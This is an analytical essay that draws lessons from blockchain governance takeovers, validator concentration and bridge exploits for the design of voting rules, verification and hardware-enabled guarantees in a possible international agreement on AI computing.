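Deception is a more familiar way to win a vote than borrowing. In May 2023, token holders of Tornado Cash, a payment-mixing service, approved a proposal that closely resembled one they had accepted before. As Feichtinger and colleagues explain, the proposal's author had included a way to replace its code after the vote. The replacement code gave the author 1.2 million votes, against about 700,000 legitimate ones, and therefore full control of the organization. The author sold some of the tokens and then proposed giving control back, but the members had to hope that this proposal would do what its description promised.

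In July 2024 a group called the Golden Boys proposed that Compound, a lending service, move $24 million worth of its tokens into a fund the group ran. Two earlier attempts had failed, one with 88% of the votes against. The group then won by acquiring more voting power, without needing to deceive voters. The vote was 682,191 to 633,636, according to The Defiant's *Compound Governance Attack Reveals Inherent Vulnerabilities Of DAOs*. About 290,000 addresses held the token, but Dotcom's *Common Vulnerabilities* reports that only 57 of them voted.

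Compound's team called this an attack, but it could also be called a shareholder dispute that the more determined side won. It was settled by threats and negotiation rather than by the voting rules. Compound's managers threatened to use their emergency powers to cancel the Golden Boys' votes, or to issue a new token that excluded the group's supporters. The two sides then agreed that the group would drop its plan in return for a scheme that paid 30% of Compound's reserves to token holders who locked up their tokens.

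At Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, the attackers targeted the administrators. Any two members of a five-person Security Council could change Drift's settings, with no waiting period. *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), an analysis by the security company BlockSec, concludes that attackers misled two members into signing harmful instructions in March 2026. The approvals had no expiry date. They became invalid when Drift changed the council's membership, but the attackers obtained new ones within days. They used these on April 1 to take about $285 million. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026), Drift described "a rapid takeover" of the council's powers.

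Nobody stole the members' keys, so better key storage would not have helped. A waiting period might have helped, by giving someone time to cancel the change of control before it took effect. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, attributes the theft to North Korean actors. That makes Drift the closest of these cases to what a treaty would face, since a state's operatives spent weeks collecting signatures from the people authorized to change the rules.

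### Twenty-eight incidents and a bad summer

These four cases are well known partly because they were expensive. The survey by Feichtinger and colleagues gives a wider view. They searched papers, audits, news reports and social media, and asked experts. They then sorted the methods used in their 28 incidents into four categories:

| Method | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Buying, borrowing or already holding enough tokens | 14 |
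| Exploiting voters' inattention or the websites they vote through | 9 |
| Exploiting flaws in code | 9 |
| Paying for votes without acquiring the tokens | 4 |

The numbers add up to more than 28 because eight incidents combined several methods. Seventeen attacks succeeded and seven failed. The remaining four incidents were apparent accidents or standing opportunities to buy votes.

Most of these incidents involved human or economic weaknesses, but almost all the serious problems that auditors had reported were flaws in code. Although the sample of audits was small, the mismatch would make sense if auditors mainly check whether a program follows its rules and attackers look for a way to satisfy those rules.

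The researchers also examined 26 organizations, large and small, as they stood at the end of March 2024. On average, only about 5% of all tokens were used in recent votes. In three organizations, one representative held more than half of the votes that token owners had assigned. In six, at least one owner had enough unassigned tokens to outvote everyone else.

Feichtinger and colleagues list many safeguards, such as longer waiting periods, caps on what one vote can spend, and a small group with a veto. Most of these have drawbacks. A veto can protect voters or overrule them, and a waiting period delays repairs as well as attacks. Before 2024, for example, a faulty update to Compound paid rewards to people who were not entitled to them. Compound's compulsory waiting period delayed the correction while users claimed about $70 million, according to Dotcom.

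Takeovers continued after the survey. Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers* counts at least seven between June 9 and August 6, 2026, with losses of about $22 million. Blockaid sells protection against such attacks and, like the survey, counts only the votes that went wrong. BonkDAO accounted for about $20 million of the losses. Its proposals needed support from only 1% of the token supply and took effect without delay, and an attacker bought enough tokens to pass one for about $4.4 million. At BarnBridge, votes worth about $600 led to a theft of about $777,000. At Unicly, the attacker briefly borrowed votes, four years after the same method was used against Beanstalk.

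### How flexHEG rules would change

The same problem arises with flexHEG devices, because states could update the rules in them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that an update could change the conditions for accepting later updates. One successful takeover might therefore be permanent.

In a companion report, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out a basic arrangement:

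- **Approval:** Every approver has to sign a new version of the rules. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states. The factory would store their public keys, which a device needs to check signatures, in each device during assembly.
- **Expiry:** Each version lasts for a fixed time, such as three months. A clock in the device keeps track, and the device locks down if its version expires and the owner has not installed another.
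- **Extension:** If the approvers can't all agree on a new version, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can prolong the current one.

Unanimous approval prevents a group of states from rewriting the rules against another state. It also lets the approver least worried about AI set the limit, because no restriction passes without its signature. Expiry prevents a state from staying on an old, looser version after its rivals have installed a stricter one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest versions might last only a month, so that approvers could force a quick repair.

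Expiry on its own would give each approver a powerful threat. If one refused to sign, every device would eventually lock down, and the others might make large concessions to avoid that. The threat would be most useful to a state that had already found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, because a lockdown would hurt only its rivals.

A much smaller case shows how such bargaining can go. In November 2023 an attacker was about to win control of funds belonging to a project called Indexed Finance. Its members had already proposed making the funds permanently inaccessible. Neither side wanted that, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. Between states, the asset at risk would be most of the world's advanced AI computing, and the party making the threat might not need that computing.

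Extensions reduce this danger but create another. Suppose all approvers sign a stricter version, and one signature is enough to extend the old one. An approver could secretly sign an extension and keep the old rules running in some of its data centers. Those devices would have no way of knowing that a newer version existed. Aarne and Petrie consider three remedies:

- More approvers could have to agree to an extension. But if there are three approvers and two must sign, any two can refuse together and make demands of the third.
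- Devices could report which version they are running. A state could still claim that some chips had gone missing in transit, when it had really moved them to a secret data center.
- The approvers' own keys could sit inside tamper-protected processors that number every signature and refuse to sign conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

A veto would do the most damage if held by a state that had escaped the rules. Aarne and Petrie imagine a state that finds a flaw affecting a very large number of devices, uses it to free its own chips, and then refuses to sign any change to the rules. If the other approvers can't extend the current version, their chips lock down. If they can, their chips keep working, but under limits that no longer bind the first state. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that even the possibility of this outcome could make a ruleset-based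 agreement unacceptable to many important states.

They think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable. Its devices only report on compliance, so states that discovered cheating could drop their own limits at once. The drawback is that any state can also leave suddenly, and the race that follows could be very fast.

### Nine votes

States could avoid individual vetoes by requiring *k* of *n* votes in place of unanimity. Take nine votes and a threshold of six. Any group with six votes can pass an update. To block one, opponents must leave its supporters with five votes at most, so they need four. In general, blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes. (Aarne and Petrie print *n* − *k*, which would be three here, but three opponents still leave six supporters.)

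Passing and blocking together always take *n* + 1 votes, or ten in this example. Each vote added to the threshold makes it one vote harder to capture the rules and one vote easier to freeze them. To see how lopsided this exchange can become, suppose that each vote independently has a 10% chance of being in hostile hands:

| Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block | Chance that hostile votes can pass an update | Chance that hostile votes can block one |
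|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 120 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 19 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 in 12 million | about 1 in 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 in 1 billion | about 3 in 5 |

The 10% figure is only an illustration, and capture would be much more likely if several states voted as a bloc. The pattern is still informative. A threshold of six already makes capture unlikely, and requiring unanimity mostly increases the risk of deadlock.

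Deadlock can happen without bad intentions. Swerve, a blockchain exchange, relied on a group of prominent people to sign its changes. Dotcom recounts that they couldn't be found when the project needed them, and development stopped.

Rival powers may nevertheless insist on vetoes. Suppose two rivals hold three votes each and three smaller states hold one each, with the threshold still at six. Either rival can pass rules against the other by winning over all three smaller states. Aarne and Petrie worry about this kind of collusion, which could produce, for example, a rule that slows down the type of chip one country uses. Each rival will therefore demand a fourth vote, which leaves one vote for everybody else. Each rival now has a veto, as it would in a treaty between the two. Anything they agree on has eight votes, so the ninth vote can never change the result.

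### Limits on future rules

Some protections would make it safer to lose a vote. Aarne and Petrie suggest a baseline ruleset, a permanent minimum of permitted computing that a device returns to when its current version of the rules expires. The baseline might allow small computations, or the use of models that the approvers had once found safe. A state that disliked a new version could fall back on the baseline, and a refusal to sign would no longer shut everything down. But Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very hard to build into early devices. They also doubt that major states would accept being confined to one, because it would keep them out of advanced AI research.

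Another possibility is a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. Designers could create one by leaving out compulsory updates, since owners would then install only versions that gave them more freedom. A future majority could not tighten the rules against a particular state, but it also could not respond to a newly discovered danger or force owners to install a security fix.

A ratchet makes more sense if the first rules are very strict. After a serious AI accident, for example, states might ban all large computations on the new devices, then allow specific kinds as they learned which were safe. Even this arrangement would weaken over time, because better algorithms could make computations below the original limit dangerous.

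Broader restrictions on future rules are even harder to write. "No rule may single out one state" is easy to put in a treaty, but a device needs a precise test to enforce it, and a limit on one type of chip may look neutral in code even if it affects only one state.

### What a state could exploit

Nobody could borrow a government's vote in an AI agreement for a few seconds or buy it on an exchange. But Aarne and Petrie mention that large multinational companies might have enough influence to negotiate votes of their own, and whoever bought control of such a company would also get its vote. States that want to prevent votes from being bought should therefore not give them to companies.

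A powerful state could more realistically gain votes through pressure than by buying them outright. It could offer a smaller state aid, weapons or access to chips in return for its vote. This matters less under unanimous approval, since a rival would still refuse to sign, but it matters a great deal under a six-of-nine rule. Pressure could also affect a group of small states that share one approver's seat, the arrangement Aarne and Petrie would use to give such states a say.

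Low turnout made it easier to pass a proposal at Compound. If every approver has to sign, a single absence would instead block the proposal, so a government in the middle of an election or a coup could hold up an urgent repair without meaning to.

The Tornado Cash trick of replacing the code after approval should fail against a well-designed device, because a digital signature covers an exact file and becomes invalid if anyone changes that file. But a party could still approve an update it has not understood, since firmware updates are long and technical, and a government with skilled engineers might hide a weakness in one. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They recommend that the parties design sensitive components together and justify each choice in detail.

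An AI agreement would be vulnerable to almost the same failure as Drift. Each approver's signature will come from an official who holds a key and depends on others to explain what the update does. States can guard keys better than a blockchain company can, but they would also face more capable opponents. A treaty could require a waiting period between the last signature and the update taking effect, during which any approver could withdraw. It would then need a faster way to repair a flaw that someone is already exploiting, but an attacker could abuse that procedure too, as happened at Beanstalk.

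States would also find it harder than blockchain projects to recover from a bad update. Compound's managers could threaten to issue a new token, and Ethereum's community could abandon one version of the record for another. A flexHEG's sealed enclosure is meant to prevent such workarounds, so if a hostile group changed the conditions for future updates, the other states might have to replace their chips.

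## Do independent validators stay independent?

The 1 in 16,000 chance that hostile votes could pass an update under a six-of-nine rule holds only if each vote carries a separate 10% risk. Suppose instead that the nine signers keep their keys at three hosting companies, three signers to a company, and that the 10% risk applies to each company. Anyone who controls two of the companies has six signatures. The chance of someone controlling at least two is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%, or about 1 in 36, even though there are still nine signers.

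The effective number of independent checkers is the smallest number of separate failures that would defeat a safeguard. Here it is two, while the rule appears to require six. The arithmetic is the same if three governments can each give orders to three signers, and an uneven spread makes matters worse:

| Signers at each of three hosts | Hosts needed to pass an update (6 signatures) | Hosts needed to block one (4 signatures) |
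|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5, 3, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number also depends on the kind of failure. If the nine signers live in nine countries, six governments would have to give orders to force an update through. But if all nine run the same program, one bug could mislead them all, so the effective number against bugs is one. An attacker will look for the lowest number, so treaty drafters should use that number too.

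### Why validators cluster

Anyone with 32 ether can become an Ethereum validator, so the number of independent checkers could in principle keep growing. But several forces push toward cartelization, in which nominally independent validators come to act as one or a few groups.

Large operators spread the cost of staff, equipment and security over many validators and can charge less. People with less than 32 ether have to pool their deposits. Lido, the largest pooling service, gives depositors a token that they can trade while their ether stays locked, and it becomes more attractive to new depositors as traders accept that token more widely. Operators also tend to choose software that many others have tested and to put machines where connections are fast. For example, one company placed its equipment for handling blocks in Ashburn, Frankfurt, Singapore and Tokyo, according to Lido's information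 for its operators.

The strongest pressure against independence comes from the profit in ordering transactions. Specialized firms called builders assemble blocks and bid for the right to have a validator publish them. According to Talos, a trading-technology company, the auction repeats every 12 seconds and the highest bid wins. A builder with access to more profitable transactions can bid more and wins more often, which gives traders a reason to send that builder their next transactions privately. Greenfield Capital estimated in August 2026 that the leading builder, Titan, makes about half of Ethereum's blocks but earns 80–85% of all builders' surplus. When a large competitor, Beaverbuild, moved its business into a shared project called BuilderNet, most of its private sources of transactions switched to Titan. Greenfield has invested in Titan's parent company, so it has an interest in making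 Titan look strong, but the mechanism it describes is plausible even without collusion.

### The takeover of Steem

Steem, a blockchain for social media, started in 2016 and attracted over a million users. Its main application, Steemit, resembled the discussion site Reddit and paid popular authors in Steem's currency. Twenty-one validators, known as block producers, kept the record. Coin holders elected 20 of them, and the last seat rotated among the runners-up. At least 17 of the 21 producers had to approve any change to the rules.

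Steem's elections were less open than they looked. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) found that only 18 producers occupied 17 of the seats over one eight-month period. In a snapshot of the votes, at least two of the three largest voters supported 19 of the top 20 producers. *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020) sensibly concluded that one should count the shareholders who choose the producers, since they control Steem much as major shareholders control a corporation.

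Steemit Inc., the company that launched Steem, was the largest holder of its coins, with about 20% of the total. It had created these coins for itself at the start and had promised not to vote with them. In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of a blockchain called TRON, bought the company and its coins without making the same promise. The elected producers responded on February 24 with a software change that stopped five accounts connected to Steemit from voting or moving their coins.

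Sun's side took control a week later. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues reconstructed the events of March 2 from the public record in *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* (2023). Within 44 minutes, three accounts had converted about $7.5 million in coins into voting power, and a single proxy, voting on behalf of those accounts and six others, had filled all 20 elected seats with candidates who previously had almost no support. The new producers lifted the freeze, and Steemit then used its own coins to vote to keep them in office.

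Much of the decisive voting power belonged to customers of cryptocurrency exchanges. According to The Block's *Tron takeover?*, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex together committed more than 42 million units of voting power. The customers had deposited their coins to trade or store them, and now faced a 13-week wait to withdraw those the exchanges had locked up for voting. Steemit's team promised an emergency change to cut the wait to between one and three days. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said he had approved the vote because he took it for a routine upgrade, and that "we didn't take a penny". Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin called the arrangement a de facto bribe, in which exchanges offer customers convenience and get their votes in return.

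If Zhao's account is right, nobody had to organize a cartel among the exchanges. Three competitors granted the same request, and none lost much by doing so. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* that eight accounts, including three belonging to exchanges and three that the producers had frozen, suddenly began voting for an identical list. Seven of the eight had never voted before. People knew that the exchanges and Steemit held large stakes, but considered them neutral and so treated a takeover as only a theoretical possibility.

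Steem's voting rules also made the takeover easier. A holder could support up to 30 candidates and give each one the full weight of the same coins. The defenders needed four elected seats to block a rule change and the attacker needed 17, but an attacker with slightly more voting power than the defenders could win every seat. If voters had to divide their coins among candidates, as they do on TRON's own blockchain, united defenders could put a quarter of their power behind each of four candidates. An attacker would have to beat that quarter in 17 seats, which takes 17/4, or 4.25 times the defenders' total. This is the best case for the defense because it assumes that the defenders coordinate. Before the takeover, many of Steem's voters had spread their support over candidates with no chance of winning.

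Users did coordinate afterwards. By Li and colleagues' count, they made nearly 40,000 voting transactions within a day, about a hundred times the usual number. Ten days later, every candidate named in a popular appeal for resistance ranked in the top 25. But the original producers decided they could not win, and on March 20 they started Hive, a copy of Steem's record that left out Steemit's original coins. Only two of the 27 leading producers stopped working on Hive, while almost all of the old producers were gone from Steem within two months.

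Li, Xu and colleagues measured the damage by dividing responsibility for each block among the voters who had elected its producer, then counting how many voters it took to account for half of the blocks. This effective number, of the kind defined above, fell from 49 to 2 on the day of the takeover and recovered to about 14 during the resistance. After the split it was 5 on Steem and 29 on Hive, so even the users who left for Hive ended up with a more concentrated system than Steem had been before the takeover.

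In May 2020 Steem's new producers went further and seized coins from 64 accounts whose owners they accused of harming Steem. CoinDesk (2020) reported that lawyers for the owners put the total at 23.6 million coins. The producers' *Steem Consensus Witness Statement* defended the change partly by noting that the old producers had frozen about $13 million of Steemit's coins over something that had not happened yet. The argument is self-serving, but it's accurate about the freeze. Each side had used a majority of validators to freeze or seize the other side's coins, and the rules allowed both actions.

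A similar dispute on another blockchain, EOS, ended differently. In late 2021 Block.one, the company that launched EOS, planned to transfer its founding stake of about 6% of all coins to another company. The leading validators, who all belonged to one foundation, blocked Block.one's control of the coins, and no takeover followed. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues attribute this to EOS's greater resistance to takeovers, although a 6% stake is a much smaller threat than a 20% one. Close coordination among the validators protected the system, at least from the foundation's point of view.

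### Votes for votes on EOS

EOS had faced accusations of cartelization since its first months. In September 2018 someone leaked a spreadsheet supposedly written by an employee of Huobi, which ran both an exchange and an EOS producer. The Block's *Leak reveals collusion on EOS blockchain* reported that the spreadsheet showed Huobi voting for 20 other producers and 16 of them voting for Huobi in return. TNW described allegations that producers also shared the proceeds. Huobi denied the allegations, and the head of Block.one mentioned only "unverified claims", according to SiliconANGLE (2018). Finance Magnates' *Democratic Values* reported that the producer Starteos publicly offered money for votes.

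Later research confirmed part of the story. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Decentralization of DPoS*, examined 135 million EOS blocks from June 2018 to August 2020. They found groups of producers who voted for one another unusually often, and these groups included 24 of the 26 accounts named in an earlier report on the allegations. They also found that one account had created 53 proxies that all voted only for the same candidate.

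EOS records every vote, so this is good evidence of mutual voting, but not of payment. Liu and colleagues also say they cannot verify whether the accounts in a group share an owner. Some mutual votes had an innocent explanation. For example, two producers who often supported each other jointly organized a voting proxy.

The evidence of concentrated voting power does not depend on the leak. Fewer than 5% of the accounts with a stake ever voted, and the richest 5% of voters held over 95% of the voting stake. Of 615 registered candidates, only 62 ever produced a block. Producers earn new coins for their work and can vote with them, which helps them keep their seats. *Characterizing Coin-Based Voting Governance in DPoS Blockchains* (Li, Xu and Duan, 2023) found the same weakness on three such blockchains. Some voters could change an election's outcome by themselves, and almost half of the coins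 had never been used to vote.

### Ethereum in 2026

Ethereum does not elect its validators, so nobody can replace them all with one vote. Its deposits, block builders, relays and software are concentrated to different degrees. Relays pass builders' blocks to validators. Each full Ethereum computer runs two main programs, one to execute transactions and one to follow the validators' votes. The figures below for deposits come from the research company Four Pillars, those for builders from Rated's *PBS Landscape*, those for relays from an earlier edition of it, and those for software from Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics*.

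| Function | Largest participant | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled deposits | Lido | 20.7% of all deposited ether | June 2026 |
| Building blocks | Titan | 50.6% of about one day's blocks | June 2026 |
| Relaying blocks | Ultra Sound | 30.6% of blocks delivered by relays | May 2024 |
| Executing transactions | Geth | about 40% of computers | June 2026 |
| Following votes | Lighthouse | 54.7% of computers | June 2026 |

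Lido's share has fallen substantially since May 2022, when it was 32.5%, just short of the one-third that would let a group stall settlement. Some people wanted Lido to limit its own growth, but Alex Svanevik, a member of the organization that runs it, told Shen (2022) that this might only help a more centralized or malicious competitor. Lido's deposits still more than doubled, from about 4.1 million ether in May 2022 to 8.6 million in June 2026, but Four Pillars' figures imply that total deposits more than tripled over the same period, from roughly 13 million to 42 million.

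Some of the new deposits went to exchanges. Will Shannon, a manager at Lido, argues in Sandmark's *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues* (2026) that Coinbase, Kraken and Binance now endanger the network more than Lido does. Shannon has an obvious interest in saying so, but Steem showed what exchanges can do with customers' coins, and a company's management can redirect all its validators with a single decision.

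The software figures are also encouraging, with some qualifications. In early 2024 a bug in a program called Nethermind took about 8% of Ethereum's validators offline. The developers fixed it within four hours, and settlement continued. At the time 84% of validators used Geth, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug*, so the same bug in Geth would have stopped settlement. Geth's share now looks much smaller, but that figure comes from Ethernodes, which counts computers rather than deposits, and one computer can serve thousands of validators. Lighthouse's majority is a concern for the same reason Geth's was. Outages don't necessarily lead validators to switch programs. A commenter on *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* noted that few switched after an outage at Prysm, Lighthouse's main competitor.

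Block building is the most concentrated job by far. In Rated's June snapshot, 16 builders were active, but three of them made 96% of the blocks. This does not prove collusion, since Titan may simply bid more than anyone else, and validators gain from high bids. But with such high concentration, only a few participants would have to agree, or receive the same order, before they could act as one, and on Ethereum they did receive something like the same order.

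### One government's rules on a global network

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a payment-mixing service. Ethereum's rules did not change, but some relays and builders began leaving out transactions that involved sanctioned addresses. Validators who used those relays helped enforce US sanctions, wherever they lived and whether or not they knew it.

MEV Watch, a site that campaigns against this filtering, currently classifies Flashbots' relay and two relays run by the company bloXroute as filtering. In May 2024 those three delivered 49% of relayed blocks, according to Rated. Relays supplied about 89% of all Ethereum blocks, so roughly 44% of all blocks came through relays that MEV Watch would have classified as filtering, assuming their policies were the same then. The classification involves some judgment. MEV Watch praises Titan's relay for not censoring, but Lido's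 information for operators says Titan also has a separate regional relay that filters according to "all applicable regulations".

Filtering on this scale causes delay more than exclusion. If a share *f* of blocks omits a transaction, its sender waits 1/(1 − *f*) blocks on average, assuming that filtering blocks arrive at random. The wait is under two blocks, or about 21 seconds, at 44%, and ten blocks, or two minutes, at 90%. A transaction becomes impossible to send only when nearly all validators filter, so Ethereum does not need every validator to resist pressure as long as enough of them are beyond its reach.

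The filtered share appears to have declined. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. In *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade* (2026), BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services, expected the share to drop further after a planned upgrade that lets builders and validators deal directly, without relays. It reasoned that a builder who refuses transactions will lose auctions to one who accepts them. That may be right, but with Titan making half of the blocks, a government could pressure that one builder and affect more blocks than any relay did in 2024.

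### Counting the checkers in an AI agreement

An agreement on AI computing would start with a few states, not thousands of validators, so hidden connections among them could leave it with too few independent checkers. Suppose nine states inspect a data center and each has a 50% chance of missing a violation. If their errors are independent, the chance that all nine miss it is 1 in 512. If they belong to three alliances whose members share intelligence and laboratories, and so tend to miss the same things, the chance could be as high as 1 in 8.

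Inspection needs fewer honest participants than Ethereum, which relies on two-thirds of its deposits to vote honestly, because one competent inspector who is free to speak can detect a violation. A cheating state would have to deceive every alliance that has its own means of checking. The effective number of inspectors is therefore the number of such alliances, which could be very small. Examining an advanced chip for hidden changes takes rare equipment and skills. A government without them will probably rely on an ally's laboratory, so its signature on the inspection report would add little to the ally's.

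The scarcity of chip makers causes a similar problem. The three clusters in Cankaya's audit room have to reproduce the original result exactly, so they probably need to use the same type of AI chip and might all depend on one manufacturer. Cankaya's supervising computers protect well against a chip that deliberately fakes a match, but less well against an ordinary flaw shared by all the chips, just as one bug in Geth could have caused errors across most of Ethereum.

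Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent, but some are connected in this way. They list untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for security features built into chips. Network taps and physical sensors both need small trusted clusters to analyze their data, so if the states use one cluster for both, anyone who compromises it defeats two layers. Separate clusters from separate suppliers would cost more, but without them the states would be counting one safeguard as two.

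Equipment vendors also answer to governments. The relays that filtered transactions were run by private companies with their own interests, which didn't need to coordinate to comply with American sanctions. If companies from one country made the taps, the sensors and the software that compares results, a single legal order could apply to all of them, and if the order were secret, the other parties to the treaty might not know about it. A treaty should therefore count vendors from the same country as a single vendor.

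### Can outsiders trust two rivals?

Aarne and Petrie propose that two rival blocs, instead of trusting each other, each make a guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything entering or leaving an AI chip would pass through both processors, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. A secret weakness in one bloc's processor would be useless unless the other had a matching one. The blocs could also make separate enclosures, one inside the other. States outside both blocs could trust the device too, "as long as they trust the blocs not to collude". Aarne and Petrie think this redundancy might be affordable even if it raised the added cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

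The argument is strong against a bloc that secretly wants to loosen the rules for itself. Using two processors raises the effective number from one to two, and the two blocs have strong reasons not to help each other. But two processors are worse than one for an outsider worried about losing access to its chips, because either bloc could cause a mismatch and lock the device. The outsider would need the continuing goodwill of both. The nine-vote example involved the same tradeoff, since making the rules harder to capture also made them easier to freeze.

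Two processors may also fail together without collusion, because they follow the same specification and a mistake in it will appear in both. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the processors also share the mechanism that compares their outputs, which has to sit in an enclosure that everyone trusts. Nested enclosures help only if neither bloc can open the other's.

The assumption that the blocs won't collude is weakest where outsiders most need it to hold. The blocs are rivals for power, but they may share an interest in keeping everyone else away from advanced AI. Baker and colleagues cite US-Soviet cooperation after the Cuban Missile Crisis as a reason to hope for agreements on AI. Outsiders could find the same history worrying, because two powers that can cooperate well enough to build a joint device can also cooperate against third parties. They might not even need to negotiate, because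 if each bloc discovered the other's hidden weakness and found it useful against outsiders, both could keep quiet.

The blocs would find it much harder to collude through hardware than through software. To plant matching weaknesses in the hardware, they would have to coordinate before production and keep many engineers silent. But they could agree on a software update that discriminates against outsiders long after the outsiders had bought the chips.

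Random inspection alone does not solve this. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing perhaps one finished device in a thousand, which would give a 63% chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered devices. If the blocs colluded, every device would contain the weakness, so any sample would include it, but outsiders would still have to recognize it. States outside the blocs would therefore need their own laboratory, independent of both blocs, and inspectors in the factories. Aarne and Petrie's plan has one representative of each major bloc on site, which leaves no obvious place for countries that belong to neither.

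### Rivals and competitors

States have better reasons to watch each other than validators do. A validator who ignores another's misconduct usually loses nothing immediately, and may gain by joining the same pool, whereas a state that overlooks a rival's secret training run could lose a military advantage. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for attempts to evade the rules and report them to an international body, much as they do for nuclear weapons. No blockchain has checkers with comparable budgets who work full time on investigating the others.

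A rival state is a good check only on things it wants to stop. Binance, Huobi and Poloniex competed for customers but still voted for the same 20 candidates on Steem, because their competition had nothing to do with the election. Two superpowers that compete over chips might likewise have no reason to oppose a rule that harms a small country.

Rivalry can also discourage disclosure. A state that finds a rival's hidden data center has good reason to expose it, unless doing so would reveal an intelligence source. But if it finds a flaw in the shared monitoring device, it may prefer to keep the flaw secret and exploit it. Aarne and Petrie fear that a state would use such a flaw to free its own chips from monitoring. They suggest giving randomly chosen devices to security researchers, who could build a reputation by exposing flaws. This would add checkers with different motives, if their governments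 let them publish.

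## Can a sound checker be fed false facts?

Independent checkers will all reach the same wrong answer if they take their facts from one source and somebody has altered it. Validators mostly avoid this problem because the facts they check are already on their own ledger. Bridges face it with every transfer, so they are the closest blockchain counterpart to treaty verification.

When a customer moves tokens over a bridge, the program that releases them on the second chain can't read the first chain's records. An outside service has to read them, wait for the transaction to settle, and deliver a signed report. The bridge depends on the assets released on one chain exactly matching those locked or destroyed on the other, a requirement that Crowdfund Insider's *KelpDAO Bridge Exploit Analysis* (2026) takes from analysts at the company Chainalysis. An attacker who gets a false report accepted receives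 real assets on the second chain without any matching assets having been locked or destroyed on the first.

Like the second chain, a state that checks a rival's data centers has to decide from signed reports whether something happened in a place it cannot see. The state can keep its evidence for years and examine it again, while a bridge pays out within minutes and usually can't take the money back. But the state's conclusions are harder to check, because no public ledger records what AI chips compute, whereas anyone can look up the first chain's ledger to find out whether the bridge was right.

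### Stolen keys, faulty tests, false facts

A bridge may accept a false report because someone stole the keys that sign reports, because the program that checks the reports is faulty, or because an honest signer with working software received false information.

The best-known case of stolen keys is Ronin, a bridge built for an online game, which lost about $624 million in 2022 after attackers obtained five of the nine keys that approved withdrawals. One company held four of the five, so a rule that seemed to require five separate break-ins required two at most. A more recent theft from Chainflip, a service for exchanging tokens across blockchains, is harder to explain. Chainflip split its signing key among 150 validators, needed 100 of them to sign, and replaced the key every three days. Someone still took $12 million with a valid signature, according to White's *Chainflip loses $12 million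 to apparent key compromise*. Chainflip says it has found the cause but has not published it. An attacker might have compromised 100 validators separately, but a weakness they all shared seems more likely.

Other bridges had faulty tests. In 2022 Wormhole accepted an approval forged in its signers' names, and a faulty software update led Nomad to treat unproven messages as proven. The BNB bridge accepted a forged proof of a transaction that had never happened. InternetUA's *Збитки від хакерських атак у жовтні сягнули $6,48 млрд* (2026), citing figures from the security company PeckShield, reports that Liquid Network, a separate blockchain for bitcoin, lost about $320 million through a software error in September 2026. Its operators paused the bridges, and the attackers returned $285 million after negotiations.

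Stolen keys and faulty tests threaten an AI agreement, but engineers know how to work on them. States can spread keys among more holders, publish the software and pay people to look for mistakes. None of that helps an honest signer who receives false information, which is how $292 million was stolen from KelpDAO in April 2026.

The KelpDAO and Liquid thefts total about $610 million, or 7% of the $8.6 billion that PeckShield counts for all cryptocurrency thefts in the first ten months of 2026, before subtracting money that was later frozen or returned. A single theft from the exchange Binance makes up $6.3 billion of that total, and the two bridge thefts account for over a quarter of the rest. Smaller thefts continue. White's *Cyber bridge exploited for almost $1 million* describes an attacker who created tokens on one chain and used them to unlock about 5.2 million real ones on another.

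Oracles have the same weakness as bridges, since they also report facts that a program cannot look up. White reports in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* that an attacker forged a price report to make a small deposit appear worth billions of dollars. The lending program then let the attacker borrow against the deposit, as it would have for anyone whose deposit really was worth that much.

### How KelpDAO's bridge accepted a false report

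KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether on deposit with Ethereum's validators. Its bridge ran on a system from the company LayerZero that lets each application choose the verifiers that check its messages. If an application requires two verifiers, the system accepts a message only when both sign the same content. KelpDAO required only one, which LayerZero itself ran.

LayerZero calls such a verifier a "Decentralized Verifier Network", but this one depended on a few servers for data about other blockchains, some run by LayerZero and others by an outside provider. According to the company's incident report of May 18 (LayerZero, 2026), attackers entered its systems weeks before the attack and took control of two of its servers. On April 18, those two servers gave false answers to the verifier and correct answers to the company's monitoring tools. The attackers also overloaded the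 outside provider's servers. When these stopped responding, the verifier automatically relied on the two that the attackers controlled.

The false answers described a transfer of 116,500 rsETH from a blockchain called Unichain. Nobody had made that transfer, but the verifier signed a report of it, and KelpDAO's program on Ethereum released the tokens. Hypernative (2026) puts the bridge's reserve at about 156,874 rsETH, so one false report released about three-quarters of it. KelpDAO paused its programs within 46 minutes, according to BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026). The pause blocked an attempt to take another 40,000 rsETH, nearly everything left.

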